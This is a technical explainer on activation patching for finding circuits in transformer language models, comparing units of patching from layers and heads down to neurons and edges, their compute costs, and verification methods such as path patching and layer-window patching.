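# Choosing granularity and verification steps in activation patching for model circuits

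## Activation patching and what it costs

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, copies the internal values of one part from one run into the other, lets that run continue, and measures how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, that part matters to how the network handles the differing detail. The method is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

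The weakness of activation patching is the amount of compute it takes. Each patch tests one part of the model and requires one run, and a language model has anywhere from a couple of dozen parts to several billion, depending on how finely you divide it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. A stack of layers then updates the stream. Each layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these adds its output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write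 the update in layer ℓ as follows, leaving out normalisation:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Each module adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier modules. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single module contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention module has several heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head turns the stream into three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, uses a softmax to convert the match scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, and the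 values determine what information it moves. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The numbers between the two matrices are called neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

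GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is still the usual test bed for patching. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons, and its residual stream is 768 numbers wide.

One can draw all this as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) traced one linguistic task in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. How sparse a circuit looks depends on the unit counted. This one contains 18% of the model's heads but only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position, because each head contributes to the task at only a few positions in the sentence.

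### One patch, step by step

Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with a sentence that begins "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time.

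Measuring the effect of a patch requires a single number for how well the model performs the task. The common choice here is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor this difference, which equals the difference in log-probability between the two names. The subtraction also cancels the contribution of components that favour both names equally, such as those that only detect that a name should come next, so the metric isolates the model's choice between the two names.

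Testing one attention head then goes like this.

1. Write a corrupted prompt: "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to". It has the same length and differs in one token, but the right answer is now "John".
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's output at the final token, "to".
3. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
4. Run the clean prompt again, and when the computation reaches the head, overwrite its output at the final token with the saved value. Everything earlier stays as it was, and every later layer recomputes from the altered stream.
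5. Record the new logit difference and subtract the clean one.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a widely used patching library, runs GPT-2 small on a pair of prompts nearly identical to this one, with shops instead of the office and a bag instead of the book. The clean prompt scores 3.337, which makes "Mary" about 28 times as likely as "John". The corrupted prompt scores −3.202. Swapping every activation at once would thus change the score by about −6.5, which gives a scale for judging a single head. A head whose patch lowered the score from 3.3 to 2.3 would account for roughly 15% of that change.

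Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the definition that the rest of the discussion relies on. For a node $n$, a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a metric $\mathcal{L}$, the patch effect on one prompt pair is

$$I(n; x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{corr}}) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{corr}}))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

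and $I(n)$ is its average over a distribution of prompt pairs. They then rank nodes by the absolute value $|I(n)|$. The sign needs some care when comparing papers. With the logit difference as metric, a helpful head has a negative effect, because corrupting it lowers the score. Kramár and colleagues mostly use the negative log-probability of the right answer, under which the same head comes out positive, and Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order.

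Results are averaged over prompts because single prompts give erratic results. The TransformerLens notebook uses eight IOI prompts built from four almost interchangeable templates, and their clean logit differences range from 1.72 to 5.77. A ranking of heads from any one of these prompts could depend a lot on its particular names and nouns.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above puts corrupted activations into a clean run, which is noising. Denoising goes the other way: it puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and checks how much of the right behaviour comes back. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* has a compact example, again on IOI. The clean prompt scores 4.276 and the corrupted prompt −2.738. The code restores the clean residual stream at one layer and one position at a time, over 12 layers and 17 positions, which takes 204 patched runs. It rescales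 each result as

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In the early layers only the position of the repeated name matters. Around layers 7 and 8 the decisive information moves to the final token and stays there.

Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy case to show that the two tests can give different results for the same component. Suppose component C produces the answer only if both A and B give it the right input. Noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B is still corrupt. If C instead needs the right input from only one of them, noising A has no effect, because B still supplies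 that input, while denoising A restores the answer.

Both arrangements occur in real models. A later head that depends on an earlier one resembles the case where C needs both inputs. The IOI circuit contains the other arrangement. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in it that copy the right name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are disabled. Noising one of the normal heads therefore understates its importance, but seldom hides it completely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, so about 30% remained measurable. Even an exact patch effect can thus be a poor guide to a component's role. Kramár and colleagues use noising in their main experiments, and "patch effect" below means the noising version unless stated otherwise.

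### Other test tasks

IOI is the most used task, but three others recur. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) give the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measure the total probability of two-digit endings above 32 minus the total for the rest. Their corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, which makes almost any ending valid.

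In factual recall, the model completes a statement about a named subject. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", with "Seattle" as the answer. They corrupt the subject by adding random noise to its token vectors, rather than using a second prompt. They then restore clean activations one state at a time and average the recovered probability over 1,000 statements.

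Subject-verb agreement is the choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" when other nouns stand between the subject and its verb. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) studied it at the level of individual neurons.

The tasks depend on different parts of the model. Wang and colleagues built their IOI circuit from attention heads alone. Hanna and colleagues found that the greater-than computation happens mainly in the last four MLPs, and Meng and colleagues traced factual recall largely to MLPs in the middle layers. A method that works well on heads in IOI may therefore not work on neurons in factual recall.

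### The price of an exhaustive sweep

A sweep patches every node in turn. A node is usually a component at one token position, since a component can matter at one token and not at another. The number of nodes is therefore the number of components times the prompt length in tokens. The IOI prompt above has 15 tokens, including the start-of-text token. The GPT-2 rows below use the formulas in Nanda's *Attribution Patching* for the number of heads and neurons in a standard transformer. The last row is Kramár and colleagues' count for DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B.

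| Model | Unit | Units in the model | Tokens in the prompt | Patched runs per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | attention head | 144 | 15 | 2,160 |
| GPT-2 small | MLP neuron | 36,864 | 15 | 552,960 |
| GPT-2 XL | attention head | 1,200 | 100 | 120,000 |
| GPT-2 XL | MLP neuron | 307,200 | 100 | 30.7 million |
| Chinchilla 70B | MLP neuron | about 2.6 million | 1,024 | 2.7 billion |

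Each patched run is a full forward pass, which takes more compute for larger models and longer prompts. At a hundred passes a second, measuring the patch effects of every neuron for one prompt pair would take about an hour and a half in GPT-2 small and about ten months in Chinchilla. That rate is optimistic for a model as large as Chinchilla.

Averaging over prompt pairs multiplies the number of passes further. Kramár and colleagues include among their test sets a cut-down version of IOI with six names, which yields 120 prompt pairs. A neuron sweep of GPT-2 small over that set would need about 66 million passes. Compute can limit even coarse sweeps of this small model. Hanna and colleagues had 10,000 greater-than prompts for measuring the model's accuracy, but for computational reasons they ran their search for components on 490. They did so even though they had only 156 components to test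 (144 heads and 12 MLPs) and patched them only at the end of the sentence.

Some patches can be skipped. In the IOI pair, the two prompts are identical up to the second mention of a name, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The activations at the first ten positions are therefore the same in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. Leaving them out keeps only five positions and reduces the neuron count from 552,960 to 184,320. The saving depends on where the prompts differ, and there is almost none if they differ in the first word. Treating the query, key, value and output of each head as separate nodes, as Kramár and colleagues do, would instead increase the number of head nodes from 2,160 to 8,640.

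Most of the results from an exhaustive sweep are also of little use. If a behaviour runs through a small subgraph, as it did in the IOI study, nearly all of the passes measure effects close to zero. The researcher usually wants only the few nodes with the largest effects, but the sweep has to test every node to find them.

A patching study therefore involves two decisions. The first is what size of unit to patch. Patching whole layers takes only a handful of forward passes but reveals little about the mechanism inside them, while patching neurons can give more detail but soon requires too many passes to be practical. The second is how many effects to measure exactly. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every node on a prompt pair, with about as much compute as four forward passes, and the researcher then chooses which estimates to check by patching.

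## Neurons, heads, layers and edges as units of patching

A patch can replace anything from the model's entire state at one token down to a single number. The table gives the usual units for GPT-2 small and the number of patches needed to cover a 15-token IOI prompt.

| Unit | What the patch replaces | Number in the model | Over 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | all 768 numbers at one position | 12 | 180 |
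| Attention or MLP output | the vector one module adds to the stream | 24 | 360 |
| Attention head | one head's share of the attention output | 144 | 2,160 |
| Query, key, value or output of a head | one vector of 64 numbers | 576 | 8,640 |
| MLP neuron | one number | 36,864 | 552,960 |
| Edge between heads and MLPs | one component's output, as a single later component receives it | 32,491 | over 487,000 |

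### What a large effect means for each unit

The residual stream at a given layer and position holds everything the model has written there so far. If patching it changes the answer, information that separates the two prompts passes through that point to the output. The patch doesn't show where the information came from, which could be any earlier component or the token itself. Patching the final position after the last layer always has the full effect, because the next-token logits depend on nothing else.

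Patching the output of one attention or MLP module isolates that module's contribution. A large effect means that this contribution differs between the prompts in a way that affects the answer. But an attention module in GPT-2 small sums the outputs of twelve heads, so the patch measures only their net effect.

Patching a single head separates its effect from that of the other eleven heads in its layer. But one head can do several unrelated jobs, and the patch tests only the job that differs between the two prompts. The patch also doesn't show whether the head's output changed because it attended to a different token or because it copied different content from the same token. Patching the head's query, key and value separately can distinguish these two cases.

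A neuron's activation is a single number, so a large patching effect localizes the signal very precisely. But a signal can be spread over many neurons. If 500 neurons carry equal shares of an effect of −1, each has an effect of only −0.002, and the sweep seems to show no effect.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one response to this problem. An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of learned directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. A patch then replaces the strength of one feature, and a large effect shows that the learned direction matters to the behaviour. The designer chooses the number of features. For GPT-2 small, an SAE 32 times as wide as the residual stream has 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons. However, the SAE never reconstructs the activation exactly, and the part it misses, the error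 term, can also carry some of the behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the error term as a node in its SAE circuits whenever it scores high enough, so those circuits can contain a part nobody can interpret.

An edge patch changes what one later component receives from an earlier one, while every other component still receives the earlier component's clean output. A large effect therefore supports a claim about the connection between those two components, which patching a neuron, head or layer cannot do.

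### Starting coarse

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest working from coarse to fine, patching the residual stream first, then smaller components, and finally using path patching to test which components interact. This can save a lot of compute. For example, if patching the MLP output of each of 12 layers at one position narrows the search to three layers, the researcher patches 9,216 neurons there instead of 36,864.

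The rule fails when a unit's parts have large effects of opposite sign that cancel, leaving the unit with a small effect. For example, an experiment might patch two attention layers of twelve heads each at the final token of an IOI prompt where swapping every activation changes the logit difference by −6.5. For simplicity, we assume that the heads' effects add up.

| | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
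| Effects of the heads | −1.60, +1.40 and ten of −0.01 | twelve of −0.06 |
| Effect of patching the whole layer | −0.30 | −0.72 |
| Largest effect of one head, ignoring sign | 1.60 | 0.06 |

A researcher who tests individual heads only in layers with an effect above 0.5 in size will test those in Q and discard P. No head in Q has an effect above 0.06. The two heads that matter, each with an effect of more than a fifth of the full change, are in P.

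Real models contain such pairs. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output and "negative name mover" heads that make the same name less likely. Layer 10, counting from zero, has one of each. Effects in a real model don't add exactly, since later layers respond to the change, but a layer's total effect still can't show how much its heads contributed in each direction.

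For heads in a small model, it is safest to skip the coarse stage. A full head sweep at one position of GPT-2 small takes 144 passes, which is a second or two at a hundred passes a second. Coarse filtering is more useful for neurons, where each discarded MLP saves 3,072 passes per position. Gradient estimates are an alternative for neurons, because they score each one separately without needing a layer total first.

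Coarse patches do have one real advantage, which concerns backup heads: patching a layer that holds both a head and its backup disables the two at once. (Patching several adjacent layers together extends the same idea to backups in different layers.)

### Adding up effects over token positions

Effects can also cancel across token positions. Most automated circuit-finding methods add up a component's or edge's scores over all tokens, then keep it everywhere or drop it everywhere. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting errors. An edge that scores +2 at one token and −1.9 at another sums to 0.1, so the method drops it, which is a false negative. An edge that scores 0.2 at each of 15 tokens sums to 3 and outranks one that scores 2.5 at a single token, which is closer to a false positive.

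They measured both errors on IOI in GPT-2 small, ranking edges with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. Letting signs cancel across positions replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while changing only the sample of prompts replaced 3.9%. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. These results only compare estimates with each other, so they show that the choice affects the ranking but don't establish which ranking is right.

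The better evidence is faithfulness, or how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is patched or ablated (set to zero or to an average value). On the greater-than task, position-aware circuits were as faithful as position-blind ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because a position-blind circuit has to include an edge at every token even if it matters at only one.

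Token positions are hard to match across prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, a list of labelled spans such as "subject" or "start year" that appear in the same order in every prompt, and add up the scores within each span. They had a language model write the schemas. For the greater-than task, it first put all four digits of the start year into one span. When they also told it which tokens most affected the output, it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human-written schema did. Circuits found with the first schema were less faithful at small sizes. Granularity therefore matters for spans of text too, because a span that is too wide can hide a distinction the model depends on.

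### Edges and path patching

A component can feed almost every later one through the residual stream. N components in sequence can have up to N(N−1)/2 connections, or edges, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of edges. The heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small have 32,491 edges, counting the token embedding as a source, the logits as a destination, and each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

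The growth is much worse for neurons. The 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small form about 623 million pairs across different layers, before multiplying by token positions. At a hundred passes a second and one pass per neuron pair, testing them all on one prompt pair would take 72 days. Patching each neuron individually, also ignoring positions, would take six minutes.

Patching edges is still worthwhile for some questions, because patching a node changes everything downstream of it. Suppose head A affects the output and head B reads from A. A might influence the output only through B, or it might write to the output directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that node patching shows an effect for both A and B in either case. Patching only the direct path from A to the output distinguishes the two cases, since that path has an effect only in the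 second.

Wang and colleagues test the path from a sending head to a receiving component as follows.

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output, holding every other head at its clean value. Save the value that the receiver takes in this run.
3. Run the clean prompt once more with only the receiver set to that saved value, and measure the change in the logit difference.

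The second step blocks any route through another head. The MLPs are not frozen, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct. Whether a route is direct therefore depends on which components the researcher freezes. Wang and colleagues used the name movers' queries as receivers and found a group of heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) developed the procedure into a general way to state and test claims about where in a model a behaviour is located.

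Path patching can show which components use which inputs, as a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda illustrates. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising each node shows that both words, the head and the neuron are necessary, but not whether the head needs "Peace" or only the neuron does. Path patching shows that only the neuron needs it, because the model still predicts "Prize" when we noise every path except those from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron.

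### Which numbers count as neurons

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement. They scored units with gradients on 300 prompt pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, set the rest to their average activations, and checked the result on 40 held-out pairs. Ablating those same neurons removed nearly all of the behaviour. Circuits of SAE features were no sparser, even though a main reason for building SAEs was the common assumption that individual neurons are too entangled to make good circuits. The count covers only MLP neurons, so it doesn't show how many attention heads the task needs.

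Part of the improvement came from a better gradient method, but more of it came from the choice of MLP activations. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output vector, after the second matrix. Arora and colleagues used the hidden values between the two matrices, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. Their explanation is that the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden value separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. Nothing comparable favours the coordinates of the output vector.

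Papers and software use "neuron" for both MLP hidden units and dimensions of the residual stream. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that offers a node level (whole heads and MLPs) and a neuron level. One of its search methods, ACDC, works only at node level because it tests edges between whole components one at a time. At neuron level, an MLP "neuron" is by default one dimension of the residual stream where the MLP reads and writes, and the user has to select hidden units as an option. This setting is worth checking first when comparing two neuron-level circuits, since it could account for a large difference in size by itself.

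Some single neurons have a strong effect. Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of Llama 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. But the full circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, which is tiny compared with the model but still too many for a person to read through. The researchers picked out by hand 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Rescaling one of these groups left the top answer unchanged.

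A circuit can also have few neurons but many edges. Arora and colleagues traced connections among the top 1,000 neurons for subject-verb agreement. They had up to 500,000 candidate edges per example and needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness.

### Pruning inside the components

A circuit drawn with heads and MLPs treats each MLP as one node, whether the behaviour needs all of its neurons or a handful. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, look inside by pruning units of several sizes at once. They attach a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 to every attention and MLP block, every head and every neuron, 55,465 masks in GPT-2 small. Each unit then outputs

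$$m \cdot h^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m) \cdot h^{\text{corrupted}}$$

A mask of 0 acts as an ordinary noising patch, and values between 0 and 1 let gradient descent adjust the masks. Training rewards the circuit for matching the full model's output and for scoring the right answer above the alternatives by a margin, and it penalises open masks. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1, and closing a block also closes everything inside it.

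The table compares the result on IOI with that of Edge Pruning, an earlier method that learns masks for edges between heads and MLPs. The KL divergence measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, and is 0 when the two are identical.

| IOI in GPT-2 small | Edge Pruning | Multi-granular node pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads removed | 43.1% | 76.4% |
| MLP blocks removed | 0% | 50.0% |
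| Neurons removed, first MLP layer | 0% | 73.6% |
| Neurons removed, second MLP layer | 0% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| KL divergence | 0.169 | 0.466 |

The zeros partly reflect how the baseline works. Edge Pruning has no masks for neurons, and Haider and colleagues count a component as removed only if Edge Pruning has cut all its connections. The layer-by-layer figures are more informative. Six of the twelve MLPs are removed entirely, which accounts for 50 percentage points of both neuron figures. In the other six, pruning removes 47% of the hidden neurons but only 20% of the second layer's "neurons", which are the 768 dimensions of the output vector. An MLP's inclusion in a coarse circuit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour uses most of that MLP.

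It is less clear how much of this pruning can be done without making the circuit less faithful to the model. The circuit predicts the right name as often, but its KL divergence is almost three times as high, so it reproduces the model's full set of predictions less well. A fair comparison would hold the divergence equal. The increase in divergence also depends on the task. On greater-than, node pruning removed 90.9% and 83.7% of the neurons in the two MLP layers, and its divergence was close to Edge Pruning's (0.048 against 0.044).

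The masks also may not find the mechanism the model normally uses, because training rewards right answers directly and can settle on any subnetwork that produces them. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand includes two heads in layer 8 that help suppress the repeated name, but the pruned circuit has no attention in layer 8. Layer 7 has heads with the same function, so the pruned circuit may rely on those. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit tends to drop redundant parts, even if the intact model uses them.

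Node masks also don't show which surviving units interact. If all the surviving units are connected to each other, the IOI circuit removes 93.7% of the model's edges, slightly less than the 94.8% that Edge Pruning removes. Pruning edges in a second stage raised the figure to about 97%.

### How the unit changes the apparent size of a circuit

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, show how much a circuit's size can depend on whether one counts heads or edges. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo with a penalty on attention between tokens. Afterwards, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible attention links, with almost no loss in predictive accuracy. They then patched components one at a time, ranked them, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the logit difference. The circuits were 1.4 to 4.5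 times smaller than in the original models when measured in heads, and 5.4 to 97 times smaller when measured in edges.

An "edge" in that study is a link from one token to another inside a single head, not a connection between two components. A head stays in the circuit if the task needs even one of its links, so counting heads misses most of the simplification. The fine-tuning also changed how the model works. The most important heads in the sparse and original GPT-2 overlapped by only 40–50%, so a sparse circuit is weak evidence of how the original model works.

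The choice of unit also affects how well a circuit scores. Seth and colleagues ran CircuitKIT on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 528 nodes or 1,179,648 "neurons" (about 90% are channels of head outputs, and the rest are hidden MLP units). They kept 70% of the units at each level. With EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages several gradients, the circuits at both levels recovered all of the behaviour when they patched the units outside the circuit with corrupted values. When they set those units to zero instead, the node circuit recovered 35% of the behaviour and the neuron circuit recovered 24%.

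Plain EAP did worse, falling from 22% for nodes to −35% for neurons in the zeroing test. The negative score means that the isolated circuit favoured the wrong name. These are single runs on one task, but they fit the idea that errors in a gradient estimate matter more when the units are small. EAP-IG took about as long for neurons (147 seconds) as for nodes (140 seconds).

### Choosing a unit

Patching the residual stream takes the fewest passes to find where in the prompt and how deep in the model the deciding information sits. Heads and MLP outputs are the natural units for finding which part of the model wrote that information, with heads patched individually wherever compute allows. Separate patches of a head's query, key and value are worth adding once the head looks important but its role is unclear.

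Neurons are a good unit for testing whether two behaviours share mechanisms. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Tasks in the same domain, such as arithmetic and code, shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, against 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Patching one task's neurons with values from the alternative prompt lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% elsewhere. Neurons for the different domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, so patching whole layers would probably have missed the separation. When no single neuron matches the concept, SAE features can serve the same purpose if the researcher can accept an error term.

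Patching edges tests claims about how components work together, and it is practical once the list of components is short. The 26 heads of the hand-traced IOI circuit form at most 325 pairs, about a hundredth of the number of edges in GPT-2 small.

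## Patching windows of adjacent layers

A window patch replaces the outputs of several adjacent layers in a single run, usually at one token position. A researcher can slide the window along the model one layer at a time and plot each result at the window's centre to get a curve.

The technique comes from the factual recall study by Meng and colleagues, who restored clean activations in runs with a noised subject. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, they restored the MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers at once, at the last token of the subject. They plotted the gain in the probability of the right answer ("Seattle" for the Space Needle prompt) at layer $l$ for the window from $l-4$ to $l+5$.

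"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used windows of ten layers because restoring a single MLP or attention output had a negligible effect in most cases, which suggested that the deciding information builds up over many layers. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the best MLP window, centred on layer 17, raised it to 15.0%, recovering a little over a third of the loss. Attention windows at the same token recovered at most 1.6 percentage points. This contrast was a large part of the argument that the model recalls facts in its middle-layer MLPs.

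### Reading a window curve

Patching a window of layers makes it harder to tell which layers matter, and a window can show an effect even when its layers don't interact. If the MLP in layer 17 were the only one that mattered, all ten windows containing it would show the same effect, and the curve would be flat from layer 12 to layer 21. If ten neighbouring layers each contributed 0.6 points independently, the window covering them would show 6 points, while a single-layer plot would show almost nothing.

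A window of the same width also covers a larger share of a shallower model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reused the ten-layer window on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, so each window covered over a third of the model instead of a fifth.

Windows near either end of the model get cut short, which can create false peaks. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and counted how many of the facts' curves peaked at each layer. With a window of ten layers, the result plotted at layer 1 came from restoring only five layers, while the result at layer 5 came from restoring all ten. Layer 5 therefore had an advantage over layers 1 to 4, and many curves peaked there. With narrower windows, those peaks moved towards layer 1, and a similar cluster at layer 24 moved towards layer 28.

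### Joint effects and summed effects

Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching adjacent layers jointly has a larger effect than the sum of patching them separately. They patched each MLP of GPT-2 XL separately at the last subject token, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the peak of that sum with the peak from patching the same number of layers jointly. Under the original settings, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across other metrics and corruption methods, it was typically at least 20% higher. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

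The excess is surprising because summing the single-layer effects can count the same effect twice. If layer 16 strengthens what layer 17 writes, the effect of patching either layer alone includes that gain, so the sum includes it twice, while the effect of patching both together includes it once. Zhang and Nanda suggest two possible reasons the joint effect is still larger. Patching a whole window may stop corrupted information from flowing between the layers inside it, or the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone.

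A two-layer example shows how each could happen. In the joint-computation case, layers 16 and 17 each write one unit of evidence for "Seattle" in the clean run and none in the corrupted run. A later head adds 2.5 to the logit difference for each unit of evidence above 0.8. Restoring one layer adds 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, while restoring both adds 2.5 × 1.2 = 3.0.

The blocking case has no threshold. Restoring layer 16 alone adds 2.5 directly, but layer 17 still receives a partly corrupted stream, and the resulting change in its output removes 2.0, for a net effect of 0.5. Restoring layer 17 alone also adds 0.5. Restoring both adds 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.0, because layer 17 now keeps its clean output whatever its input.

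| Change in logit difference | Joint computation | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 restored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 17 restored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both restored in one run | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Layer 16 restored, layer 17 held at its corrupted output | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The window and the single-layer patches give identical results in the two cases. Only the extra run in the last row separates them.

Measuring probability can also produce an excess by itself. Suppose the right answer starts 4 logits behind its only rival, and restoring either of two layers adds 2. Its probability rises from 1.8% to 11.9% with one layer restored and to 50% with both, so the joint effect is 2.4 times the sum of the separate effects even though the logits add. This probably accounts for some of the excess under the original settings, but it can't account for all of it if the excess persists with logit difference as the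 metric, as Zhang and Nanda's comparison suggests.

The strong mid-layer peak depends on the type of corruption as well as the window. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak was two to five times higher with noise than when they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. With five-layer windows, noise produced a clear peak near layer 16 that was hardly visible with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that did not occur in training.

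Meng and colleagues also tested the role of MLPs without restoring a window of them. They inserted one clean residual-stream state at the last subject token while freezing the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. This supports a role for the middle MLPs as a group but doesn't single out any one layer.

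Patching one site at a time misses interactions between sites. A cubic polynomial in two variables has ten terms, and three of them ($xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$) vanish whenever either variable is zero. If zero stands for "not patched", single patches can never detect those three. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that the share of undetectable terms in a cubic is 30.0% for two sites and 71.4% for five, when the connection from the sites is affine (linear plus a constant). It also reports that in 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the predicted interaction was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when both sites were patched at once. The runs had passed a screening step, so they can't be used to estimate how common strong interactions are.

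### Sets of layers that are not adjacent

Effects sometimes do add up. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave the 16-layer model Pythia-1B eight worked examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog, and the model answered "cat". Liu then copied in attention outputs at the final token from a matched prompt with balanced labels and measured how much of the lost probability of "dog" returned. Attention layers 7, 10 and 11 recovered 47.8%, 25.9% and 42.4% alone, which sums to 116.1%. Together they recovered 113.5%. (A figure above 100% means that the patched model favoured "dog" more than it did on the balanced prompt.)

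Liu tested all 560 sets of three layers. The average set recovered 18.0%, only 1.4% of the sets recovered more than 80%, and the set of layers 7, 10 and 11 ranked second. A sliding window of width three would have covered only 14 sets and missed that one, since its layers aren't adjacent. A single-layer sweep finds it in 16 runs, because these are the three strongest layers individually.

In the same study, some joint effects also differ clearly from the sum of their parts. The table compares each joint effect with that sum, or with the highest value the sum could have.

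| Components patched together | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, attention layers 7, 10 and 11 | 116.1% | 113.5% |
| Pythia-1B, attention layers 7, 8 and 11 | under 101.2% | 125.4% |
| Pythia-1B, top four attention heads | at most 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, top five layers | at most 33.5% | 89.2% |

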